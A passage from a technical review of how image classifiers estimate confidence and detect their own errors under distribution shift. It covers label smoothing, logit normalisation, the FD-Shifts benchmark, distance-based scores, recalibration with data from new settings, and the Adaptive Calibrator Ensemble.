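On ImageNet, label smoothing slightly lowered the networks' error rate when they classified every image, but raised it when they classified only the images they were most confident about. If the user required an error rate of at most 1%, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images.

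Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had trained only on photographs. The table shows the ResNet-50's results when it answers only the 9,088 images (10% of the mixture) on which it is most confident.

| Training | Sketches answered | Errors on sketches | Errors on photographs | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 74 | 94 | 1.8% |
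| Smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 174 | 5.2% |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 225 | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 258 | 10.0% |

Smoothing nearly doubles the errors on photographs at λ = 0.1 and quadruples those on sketches. The effect is weaker in a vision transformer, where selective risk rises from 1.4% to 2.9% at λ = 0.1.

Photographs and sketches differ in medium but show the same kinds of object, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on unseen subtypes or new camera locations. The mechanism gives some reason to expect harm there too, because the network has learned those images less well, but the size of the effect is unknown. The effect may also be smaller at the λ of 0.05 that Roschewitz and colleagues used, because the extra push is proportional to λ.

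For a system that abstains, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling is safer than label smoothing. Roschewitz and colleagues found no consistent calibration benefit from smoothing once they recalibrated, so there is little reason to risk a worse ranking of predictions by confidence. Users of downloaded networks may not have this choice. Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it, and they found it in the public training code for EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt.

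### Two repairs for the ranking

If the top logit reveals something about errors that the softmax confidence misses, a different score can use it without retraining. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed logit normalisation. The version that Xia and colleagues applied subtracts the mean logit z̄ and divides by a norm:

score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σ_k |z_k − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

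The developer picks the power p that gives the lowest AURC on labelled validation images. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives one image two high logits, 10 and 8, and a second image 14 and 12, with all other logits at zero. Softmax gives the second image higher confidence, 88% against 85%. With p = 5, the normalised scores are 0.945 for the first and 0.927 for the second, so the order reverses. Normalisation lowers the scores of predictions with a high top logit, which are more often wrong after label smoothing.

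In Xia and colleagues' experiments, this brought the smoothed networks' risk-coverage curves close to those of networks trained with cross-entropy. It did little for the cross-entropy networks, whose top logits contained no such information. Cattelan and Silva tested the method on 84 public ImageNet classifiers. One of these, the large EfficientNet-V2 from Galil and colleagues' comparison, never reached an error rate below 5% with softmax confidence. With the method, it reached an error rate of 2% while answering 55.3% of the images. Cattelan and Silva also report that methods that helped in-distribution still helped under shift.

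Zhu and colleagues changed the training instead. They looked for flat minima, meaning network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Their reasoning is that a correct prediction survives such changes only if the true class leads the others by a wide margin, so flatness should keep correct predictions confident. They combined two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the weights θ against the worst small disturbance ε:

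min_θ max_ε L(θ + ε)

Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in the training run. The result is a single network, so unlike an ensemble, it needs no extra compute at inference.

| 110-layer ResNet | Failure AUROC | AURC (thousandths) | ECE, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.908 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, flat minima | 0.938 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.850 | 93.9 | 15.7 |
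| CIFAR-100, flat minima | 0.872 | 69.5 | 3.4 |

Ranking and calibration improved together, so they don't always conflict. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, failure AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.05 across four architectures. This is encouraging, but noise and blur already lower a network's confidence more than new subtypes do, so the experiment doesn't show whether flat minima help on clear photos of unfamiliar animals.

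### Keeping the uncertainty of an early network

Zhu and colleagues also noticed that late in training, accuracy kept rising while failure AUROC fell. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues report a similar pattern for calibration. ECE reached its lowest point early in training and then grew, while accuracy improved only a little.

Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the network from the early epoch that they select on validation data and uses it as a reference for the full training run. The loss is:

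L = −log p_y + α · KL(e ‖ p) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. p is the current prediction, and e is the saved network's prediction for the same image. The third set, q, depends on how close the image's early features are to each class's average features.

Minimising this loss amounts to training on softened labels, with a target for the true class of:

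(1 + α·e_y + β·q_y) / (1 + α + β)

With α = β = 0.2, an image gets a target of 0.994 if e_y and q_y were both 0.98, and 0.886 if both were 0.6. Label smoothing would give the easy and the hard image the same target. Because EUA-Cal preserves the difference between them, it might avoid the damage to the ranking. This is a conjecture, since Xie and colleagues' main results don't include failure AUROC.

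| ResNet-50, ECE in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.4 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Label smoothing | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Focal loss | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| EUA-Cal with a late reference network | 2.1 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| EUA-Cal | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to one point. The results with a late reference network show that using an early one matters, and that training towards another network's predictions isn't enough on its own. But the best competing methods came within about 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which is less than the variation between training runs. The main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which removed the consistent differences between losses in Roschewitz and colleagues' study.

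Xie and colleagues tested EUA-Cal on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it had lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity level. They also tested new-class shift, where the AUROC for separating familiar images from images of other datasets was on average 1.3 points higher than with cross-entropy. Neither test includes unseen subtypes or new camera locations. The early network's uncertainty is about the training images, so it can help the final network learn which familiar images are hard, but it contains no direct information about a subtype missing from the training set.

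## Do specialised confidence scores catch more errors than the softmax?

Developers can also leave a classifier as it is and rank its predictions by a different score. Researchers have proposed many such scores and usually report that they beat the largest softmax probability. In a broad comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, none of the specialised scores consistently beat softmax baselines on unseen subtypes, new cameras, a new hospital and corrupted images. Some did better on images from outside the trained classes. Of the five later proposals below, only one includes a test at new camera locations, where it tied with the softmax, and none includes a test on unseen subtypes.

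### What each score measures

Four common scores need only the logits z or the softmax probabilities p of a single image:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

maximum logit = max_k z_k

negative energy = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

logit margin = z_(1) − z_(2)

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the classes, so low entropy means high confidence. For the maximum logit, negative energy and the margin, a higher value means more confidence. Negative energy is a smooth version of the maximum logit, and the margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

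These scores can disagree about which of two predictions is safer:

| Score | Image A, logits (10, 8, 0) | Image B, logits (4, 1, 0) | More trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88% | 94% | B |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.27 | B |
| Logit margin | 2 | 3 | B |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 | A |
| Negative energy | 10.1 | 4.1 | A |

Image A contains strong evidence for two classes, while Image B contains little evidence for any class, though one has a clear lead. The softmax, entropy and margin should therefore catch confusions between trained classes, such as mistaking a coyote for a dog. The maximum logit and energy should catch images with few of the features the network learned to recognise, such as images of a species outside the trained classes.

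Monte Carlo dropout averages the softmax over many passes, each with random units switched off. The passes also give a measure of their disagreement called mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. If half the passes give one of two classes 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. If every pass gives 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. In theory, the first case suggests an image unlike the training data and the second an ambiguous image.

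ConfidNet's extra network estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier wrongly predicts "wolf" with 70% probability and gives the true class, "fox", 20%, the ideal ConfidNet score is 20%. ConfidNet should catch mistakes that resemble those the classifier made on ConfidNet's training images.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and uses the features h from a late layer of the network:

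d² = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within classes. Its inverse makes a deviation count for more in directions where features vary little. For example, a deviation of 3 counts as 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3, but as 6 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. A large distance from every class should indicate that an image is unlike anything in the training set.

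### Unusual images and wrong predictions

Energy and Mahalanobis distance scores became popular in research on out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether a score can separate familiar images from unusual ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that most of this research aims to catch a classifier's errors but never measures whether the scores catch them.

Detecting unusual images can be very different from detecting errors. For example, a classifier might be right on 90 of 100 familiar images and 60 of 100 images of unseen subtypes. A perfect detector of unusual images would reject all 100 unfamiliar ones, discarding 60 correct answers and leaving 10 wrong ones among the familiar images. A perfect failure detector would reject only the 50 wrong answers. The usual out-of-distribution test would give the first detector a perfect score, although its failure AUROC is only 0.70.

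It is also unclear which images should count as outliers. People could reasonably disagree about whether a brown bear is an outlier for a network trained on black bears. Whether the network's answer is wrong is much clearer. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label where no classifier is involved, as in some anomaly detection.

Detecting out-of-distribution images and detecting failures are nearly the same task under new-class shift, because every prediction on an image of a new class is wrong. The tasks differ only on images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Accepting these errors improves a score's result on an out-of-distribution test but worsens it on an ordinary failure test. Jaeger and colleagues exclude these errors when they evaluate new-class shift, so the result depends on how well the score separates correct predictions from images of new classes.

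### The FD-Shifts comparison

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare scores from these separate research fields. They trained classifiers on six datasets: iWildCam, the BREEDS task Entity-13, Camelyon17, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). For CIFAR-100, they also created a subtype shift by grouping the classes into superclasses and holding out one class from each. The corruption tests use 15 types of image damage at five strengths. The tests on new classes use images from other datasets or, for iWildCam and SVHN, from the 40% of classes withheld from training.

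The study compared 13 scores: the softmax, entropy, the maximum logit, five versions of Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, another learned confidence score, the Mahalanobis distance, and two scores from Deep Gamblers, a training method that teaches the network when to abstain. It didn't include energy or the logit margin. The classifiers were small convolutional networks (CNNs) and ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers. The Mahalanobis distance was tested only on the transformers.

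The table gives AURC in thousandths for selected scores and shifts. Values are comparable only within a column and for the same type of classifier.

| Classifier and score | iWildCam, new cameras | BREEDS, unseen subtypes | Camelyon17, new hospital | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | iWildCam, new species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, softmax | 69.5 | 175 | 143 | 289 | 321 | 217 |
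| CNN, dropout softmax | 65.9 | 173 | 151 | 269 | 318 | 180 |
| CNN, entropy | 69.9 | 174 | 143 | 308 | 289 | 215 |
| CNN, maximum logit | 87.8 | 188 | 143 | 312 | 270 | 240 |
| CNN, ConfidNet | 144 | 176 | 132 | 290 | 285 | 214 |
| Transformer, softmax | 70.6 | 105 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 255 | 267 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 170 | 159 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 222 | 360 |

On unseen BREEDS subtypes, the choice of confidence score makes little difference for the CNN. The results in the table all fall between 173 and 188, while a perfect ranking of the softmax classifier's errors would get about 76 and a random ranking about 364. So none of the specialised scores catches many of the errors the softmax misses. This would make sense if the features of an unseen subtype resemble those of a familiar class, as they did in Su and colleagues' networks.

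ConfidNet does very badly at iWildCam's new cameras, but it also does badly at familiar ones, where its AURC is 143 and the softmax's is 62.3, so location shift isn't the cause. One possible reason is that ConfidNet trains on the classifier's own training images, on which a well-fitted network makes few mistakes to learn from. ConfidNet does beat the softmax at the new hospital in Camelyon17, though results on that dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them.

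Distance and logit scores beat the softmax on some new classes. When the CIFAR-100 classifiers are tested on Tiny ImageNet, the maximum logit lowers the CNN's AURC from 321 to 270, and the Mahalanobis distance lowers the transformer's from 255 to 222. But both scores are worse than the softmax on iWildCam's withheld species and on images of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and objects of CIFAR-100 (544 against 533 for the CNN, and 470 against 456 for the transformer). A score designed for new classes may therefore not help a user who expects new species at a camera trap.

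The softmax baseline that specialised scores failed to beat consists of two scores, the plain softmax and its average over dropout passes. Dropout helps the CNN in most columns, but with the transformer it raises AURC from 70.6 to 145 at the new cameras and from 62.5 to 304 at the new hospital. Some of this increase comes from the classifier, because the dropout version requires different training and makes more errors at new cameras.

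The results also don't support the theory that different measures catch different kinds of uncertainty. The average entropy of the dropout passes, which should reflect ambiguity, generally beat mutual information on in-distribution images, as the theory predicts. But mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, had no clear advantage under shift, where it should help most.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, since changing the metric from AURC to AUGRC reorders many of these scores. The large losses are more convincing, and they suggest why papers on new scores can be misleading. The three learned scores tested with the CNNs had looked good on the datasets their designers chose, but didn't generalise to harder datasets or other shifts.

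Jaeger and colleagues also checked calibration. Platt scaling can turn a score such as a distance into a probability by passing it through an S-shaped curve fitted on labelled images. After this step, dropout entropy for the CNN had competitive calibration errors, and so did the Mahalanobis distance for the transformer, despite its poor ranking.

### How rounding can reverse a comparison

The softmax loses information when the top logit has a very large lead. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the lead. Computers usually store numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision 1 plus anything smaller than about 0.00000006 is exactly 1. The confidence therefore rounds to 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, so images with leads of 18 and 25 get the same score. The limit is about 8 with 16-bit numbers and about 37 with 64-bit numbers.

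Scores computed directly from the logits or features don't have this problem, so they can look better than they are. The table shows in-distribution AURC, in thousandths, for the vision transformer.

| Dataset | Softmax, 32 bits | Softmax, 64 bits | Rival score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | 4.56 | 1.89 | 3.49 (maximum logit) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 0.95 | 1.48 (Mahalanobis) |

Both competing scores outperform the 32-bit softmax but not the 64-bit one, so a researcher who kept the default 32-bit precision would wrongly conclude that they are better than the softmax. On BREEDS, 32-bit rounding affects 53% of the transformer's confidences and lowers its failure AUROC from 0.944 to 0.889. Rounding matters much less for the CNNs, whose confidences are less extreme. Its effect also depends on whether the misclassified images are among those whose confidences become tied. On iWildCam, rounding affects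 15% of the transformer's confidences but raises AURC only from 177.0 to 177.8.

Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their main comparison, so they compared the specialised scores with the softmax at its best. Anyone who reports a gain for a new score on a very accurate network should state the numerical precision they used.

### Margins between the top logits

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue for the logit margin because, unlike the softmax, it ranks images the same way whatever the scale of the logits. They also tested a geometric margin, which first converts each logit into a distance from a decision boundary by dividing it by the length of its class's weight vector.

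Four overlapping clusters of points, one for each class, illustrate the difference between the softmax and the geometric margin. When the system may reject a fifth of the points, the softmax mostly rejects those near the centre, where all four classes meet. The geometric margin rejects points all along the boundaries between classes, where a small shift is most likely to change the answer. The geometric margin's advantage in this example disappears at high coverage if the shift is large enough to mix the clusters thoroughly.

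Liang and colleagues used trained networks without changing them, so every score was tested on the same errors. For ImageNet, the table shows results for EVA, a vision transformer with 88.8% accuracy. For iWildCam, it shows results for a fine-tuned model that led the WILDS ranking at the time. All values are AURC in thousandths.

| Test images | Softmax | Logit margin | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
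| ImageNet | 33.8 | 23.9 | 45.7 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet and corrupted images | 59.3 | 47.7 | 76.4 | 111 |
| ImageNet and new classes | 126 | 117 | 149 | 181 |
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 100 | 102 | 247 | 299 |
| iWildCam, familiar and new cameras | 101 | 100 | 279 | 344 |

The margin is clearly better than the softmax on ImageNet, by a similar amount with and without shift. The gain is about 10 thousandths on ordinary images, 12 with corrupted images and 9 with new classes. The softmax also does surprisingly badly on the predictions it scores as most confident. Between zero and 10% coverage of the ordinary images, its selective risk averages 3.2%, compared with 0.16% for the margin. This suggests that the margin repairs a fault in EVA's softmax, rather than being especially good at handling shift. Label smoothing during training is one possible cause of the fault.

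About 84% of the images in iWildCam's mixed test come from new cameras, so it does test location shift. The margin and the softmax tie on it, though the better choice depends on coverage. The softmax has the lower selective risk averaged over coverages up to 10% (1.4%, against 1.8% for the margin), but the margin has the lower risk averaged over coverages up to 50% (3.2%, against 3.6% for the softmax).

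The iWildCam results, which come from a newer model, support FD-Shifts. Energy and the maximum logit, which many researchers use to detect new classes, have two to three times the AURC of the softmax. Liang and colleagues also tested a network trained to abstain. It did about as well as the margin on CIFAR-10 but worse than both the margin and the softmax on ImageNet.

### Training the network to treat odd images differently

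*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) changes both the training and the score. The motivation is that some training images don't fit their labels well, such as a picture labelled "horse" that shows a person wearing a horse's head. Forcing the network to be certain about these images may teach it to be overconfident on others.

During training, the method compares the mean and variance of each image's features with those of up to 20,000 images that the network recently classified correctly. The closest match determines the image's typicalness τ, from 0 (unusual) to 1 (typical). The method then splits the logits into a direction and a length, and replaces the length with:

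T(τ) = 10 + 90(1 − τ)

A typical image gets a short length and an unusual one a long length. If the correct class leads by 0.1 in the direction of the logits, a two-class softmax gives it 73% at a length of 10 and 99.995% at a length of 100. The typical image therefore still pushes the network to improve its direction, while the unusual image hardly does. The full loss adds ordinary cross-entropy, with more weight on unusual images:

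loss = τ · L_direction + (1 − τ) · L_cross-entropy

After training, the confidence is the top logit divided by the length of the logit vector. Training and scoring a ResNet-50 this way lowered its AURC on ordinary ImageNet images from 72.7 thousandths to 64.7, with almost the same accuracy. The training is essential, because the same score had an AURC of 103.0 thousandths on a normally trained network.

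On CIFAR-100, typicalness improved the AURC of a 110-layer ResNet from 99.8 to 90.6 (lower is better). But Zhu and colleagues' flat-minima training, which keeps the plain softmax score, reached 69.8. Adding typicalness to flat-minima training raised in-distribution AURC slightly, to 73.2, but lowered AURC from 345 to 321 when half of the test images were house numbers.

The study also includes images from WILDS, but only as unfamiliar pictures that an ImageNet classifier should reject. AURC on the mixture fell from 327 to 289, a clear gain in detecting new classes. This test doesn't measure how well the method works when a camera-trap classifier has to recognise trained species at a new site. The method therefore beats an ordinary softmax in-distribution and on new classes, but its results don't contradict the FD-Shifts results on unseen subtypes and new cameras.

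### Adding distance to the softmax

A distance that ranks errors badly by itself might still help if it catches errors that the softmax misses. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) designed a score called CANARY to isolate what a distance adds to the softmax. They argue that most distances mainly measure how well an image fits one class rather than another, which the softmax already measures.

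CANARY works on the features of a trained network. It first finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most and removes them. What remains is called the residual. It then measures how far the image's residual lies from the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class. Finally, it converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images and combines them:

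score = w · ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(residual percentile)

A higher residual percentile means a more typical image. With w = 0.9, an image with a softmax percentile of 0.30 and a residual percentile of 0.02 scores −1.47, while one with 0.25 and 0.60 scores −1.30. The second image ranks higher despite its lower softmax confidence because the first image's features are very unusual for its predicted class. The developer chooses w on in-distribution validation images. In the main experiments, w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the softmax had most of the weight.

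| ImageNet network | Failure AUROC, softmax | CANARY | Mahalanobis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.423 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.776 |

These are averages over 77 shifted test sets. CANARY matched or beat the softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set, measured by AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. The gains were consistent but small, and 375 of the 385 combinations involve artificial corruptions. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, or artistic renditions of the same objects. They were also larger where the softmax ranked in-distribution errors poorly, so a developer can estimate the benefit in advance.

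None of the tests holds out subtypes or camera locations. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. Unseen subtypes may often cause this kind of error, at least in networks trained from scratch, which represent unseen subtypes much like familiar images. CANARY might help more with a pretrained network, which separates unseen subtypes from familiar images better, but that would need testing.

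Adding a distance can also make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) put each feature on the same scale, then measured the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class. It used logistic regression to combine this distance with the softmax and entropy, and tested the result on one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Failure AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
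|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.923 | 8 |
| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding the distance quadrupled the errors among the most trusted half of the predictions. Gogulapati suggests that the softmax values of confident predictions are so close together that a little noise from the distance can reorder them. CANARY may avoid this by using percentiles, which spread these values out, and by choosing its weight for ranking quality, whereas logistic regression fits the probability of an error. CANARY's distance is also more elaborate, so the two studies don't show which difference matters most.

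The weaker ranking reduces the number of images the system can answer when a user wants a guaranteed error rate. Gogulapati chose thresholds so that a statistical upper bound on the error rate among answered images stayed below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, the system could answer 84.8% of test images using entropy and 80.6% using a combined score from all three signals. With only 250, it could still answer 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold for the combined score met the requirement.

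Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted images, and its guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Its result agrees with FD-Shifts but provides no evidence about unseen subtypes or new cameras.

### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Another idea is to alter an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild changes: a rotation of two degrees, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is:

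C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

S is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and D is the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes leave the class the same and D is 0.10, C is 0.87.

On unaltered images, consistency detected errors less well than the softmax for every family of networks. For CNNs with frozen features, its failure AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the softmax. Consistency also requires seven passes through the network and took 8 to 15 times as long.

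Kalita and Singh explain this with a simple bound. A small change flips the prediction only if another logit overtakes the top one, which requires:

margin ≤ √2 · ‖change in the logits‖

The margin can be computed without altering the image, so consistency adds information only if wrong predictions have larger logit changes than correct ones with the same margin. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of just 0.515, which means that most of what consistency measures is already in the logits.

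One exception is CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial noise, where consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score that used only blur reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Across all corruptions, though, consistency scored 0.828 and the softmax 0.835.

A developer would benefit from this only if they knew which corruption to expect. Adding consistency to a model that predicts errors from the softmax and margin raised its AUROC under noise by 0.13 with labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.002 with labelled examples of other families of corruption. Kalita and Singh didn't test unseen subtypes or new locations, neither of which adds noise that blur can remove.

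Consistency also helps detect deliberate attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to produce a confident error. It separated images altered by a weak attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while the softmax scored 0.37 because the attack raised confidence. With a stronger attack, an attacker who knew about the check could bring consistency down to 0.09, but only 6% of those attempts still changed the prediction.

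A related method, averaging the softmax over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, did beat the ordinary softmax on clean images. It raised failure AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but made no difference for another 13 networks with frozen features. Like dropout, it averages softmax predictions instead of measuring how much they disagree.

### When better ranking is not enough

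Even a perfect confidence score has limited value if the classifier gets most images wrong and the system can decline only a few. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite images, provides an extreme case. The researchers froze 16 image encoders, trained a simple classifier on each, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Among other things, they measured accuracy after the system declines the 10% of images with the lowest softmax confidence.

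The table uses their average accuracies over four classification datasets. The last column shows the most that declining 10% of images could achieve if every declined image were an error.

| Test images | Accuracy, all answered | Best possible accuracy at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 93% |
| Moderate cloud (level 3 of 5) | 34% | 38% |
| Heaviest cloud (level 5) | 15% | 17% |

On clean images, abstention could remove more than half of the errors. Under the heaviest cloud, it could raise accuracy by less than two points, whichever confidence score was used. The networks also remained overconfident, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstaining when confidence is low can't avoid errors made with high confidence.

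The pretraining data affected how often this happened. Under corruption, about 14% of predictions by encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose features had moved more than usual. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, the share was about 6%. The satellite encoders' features changed less overall under corruption, and these encoders' confidence hardly fell as the change grew. The comparison covers only 15 encoders, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

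A system could instead decline more images as conditions get worse. To be right on half of its answers under the heaviest cloud, it would have to decline at least 70% of the images, even if its confidence score ranked them perfectly. With a fixed confidence threshold, it won't decline more images if confidence stays high, and in this study the system still answered nearly every image under the heaviest cloud.

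## What can data from the new setting add?

The repairs described so far use images from the original setting or photographs unrelated to the task. A developer may also have labelled images from several settings, unlabelled images from the new one, or a few labelled images from it. Labelled images from several settings help if the new setting resembles those settings. Unlabelled images can reduce overconfidence and give a rough estimate of accuracy, but only under assumptions that the developer can't confirm from the images. About a hundred labelled images from the new setting are enough to reveal a large rise in errors.

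### Labelled images from several settings

A single temperature may be too low for one camera and too high for another, even if it suits their combined images. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to a pool of clean and corrupted ImageNet photographs. The network looked well calibrated on the whole pool but was much less well calibrated on many of the individual corruptions.

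Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, gives each image its own temperature:

1. Fit a temperature for each domain, such as each camera, on its labelled images.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from an image's features in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Apply the predicted temperature to each new image.

Suppose one feature measures how dark an image is. Three cameras have typical values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and need temperatures of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. The regression then sets the temperature to four times the darkness, so an image from a new camera with a value of 0.5 gets a temperature of 2.0. This works if the new domain is close to a mixture of the known ones and if the features reflect whatever makes the confidence unreliable.

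The table gives a ResNet-50's ECE in points, averaged over domains that played no part in the calibration.

| Dataset | No recalibration | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

Both forms of temperature scaling used the same labelled images, so the gain comes from letting the temperature vary. ImageNet-C is a favourable case, because the researchers calibrated on the mildest and most severe corruptions and tested on the levels in between. RxRx1 is a harder test, where they calibrated on four laboratory experiments and tested on 14 others. With a varying temperature, mean confidence on those 14 was also within 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 13.7 for a single temperature.

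Yu and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method for new camera traps, for example, but they tested it on these three datasets. For iWildCam, the developer would need labelled images from several cameras that the network hasn't trained on. The method is less promising for unseen subtypes, because a network trained from scratch gives them much the same features as familiar images, so the regression would give them much the same temperature.

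### Reweighting the familiar images

Unlabelled images from the new setting show which kinds of image have become more or less common there. Importance weighting uses this to make the labelled familiar images stand in for the new ones. Each familiar image x gets the weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_familiar(x)

Here p is how often images like x occur in each setting. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image doesn't. If so, the weighted error rate on familiar images equals the error rate in the new setting. A developer can also recalibrate for the new setting by choosing the temperature that minimises the weighted loss −Σ w(x) log q(y).

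Suppose 80% of the familiar images show daytime scenes and 20% show night scenes, and the classifier gets 90% of the daytime images and 60% of the night images right. Its overall accuracy is 84%. At a new camera, 40% of the images show daytime scenes and 60% show night scenes, so the weights are 40/80 = 0.5 for daytime images and 60/20 = 3 for night images. The weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 90% + 0.2 × 3 × 60% = 72%, which is correct for the new camera if nothing else has changed.

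The method fails when the new setting contains something the familiar images lack. Suppose 10% of the new images show snow, 40% show daytime scenes without snow and 50% show night scenes without snow. No familiar image shows snow, so p_familiar is zero for the snow images and no labelled image can represent them. Accuracy in the new setting could be anywhere from 66%, if the classifier gets all the snow images wrong, to 76%, if it gets them all right. An unseen subtype or background causes the same problem.

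Weights also become unstable when the familiar images contain only a few relevant examples. If 10 of 1,000 labelled images show snow and half of the new images do, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50. Together, these 10 images carry half the total weight, and the 1,000 weighted images are about as informative as 40 equally weighted ones.

### Two explanations for the same unlabelled images

Even when every kind of image is familiar, unlabelled images may not be enough to determine the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of ocelots and foxes predicts "ocelot" when it detects spots and "fox" otherwise. It detects spots in 60% of ocelot images and, by mistake, in 10% of fox images. At familiar cameras, 86% of its ocelot predictions and 69% of its fox predictions are right. At a new camera, it detects spots in only 15% of the images.

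| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Each prediction is as reliable as before | Each species looks as it did before |
| Ocelot predictions that are right | 86% | 40% |
| Fox predictions that are right | 69% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 87% |

Under label shift, the species frequencies have changed and ocelots now make up 10% of the animals. Both explanations fit the unlabelled images perfectly, but the calibrated confidence in "ocelot" would be 86% under one and 40% under the other.

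Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the shift or the classifier, nobody can determine accuracy in the new setting, even with complete knowledge of the familiar data and of the new images but not their labels. A method that always gives the right answer under covariate shift will give a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. Both kinds of shift can occur together at a new camera trap.

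### Adapting the temperature to unlabelled images

The Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble, or ACE, uses a fall in mean confidence as a sign that the new images are harder. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, designed it after finding that the best recalibration depends on the ratio of wrong to right predictions in the data used to fit it. They fit one calibrator on the ordinary validation set and another on a "hard" version. The hard set keeps all the errors but only one correct prediction for every ten errors, which gives an accuracy of 9%. With temperature scaling, ACE then combines the two temperatures:

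α = mean confidence on new images / mean confidence on familiar images

1/T = α/T_easy + (1 − α)/T_hard

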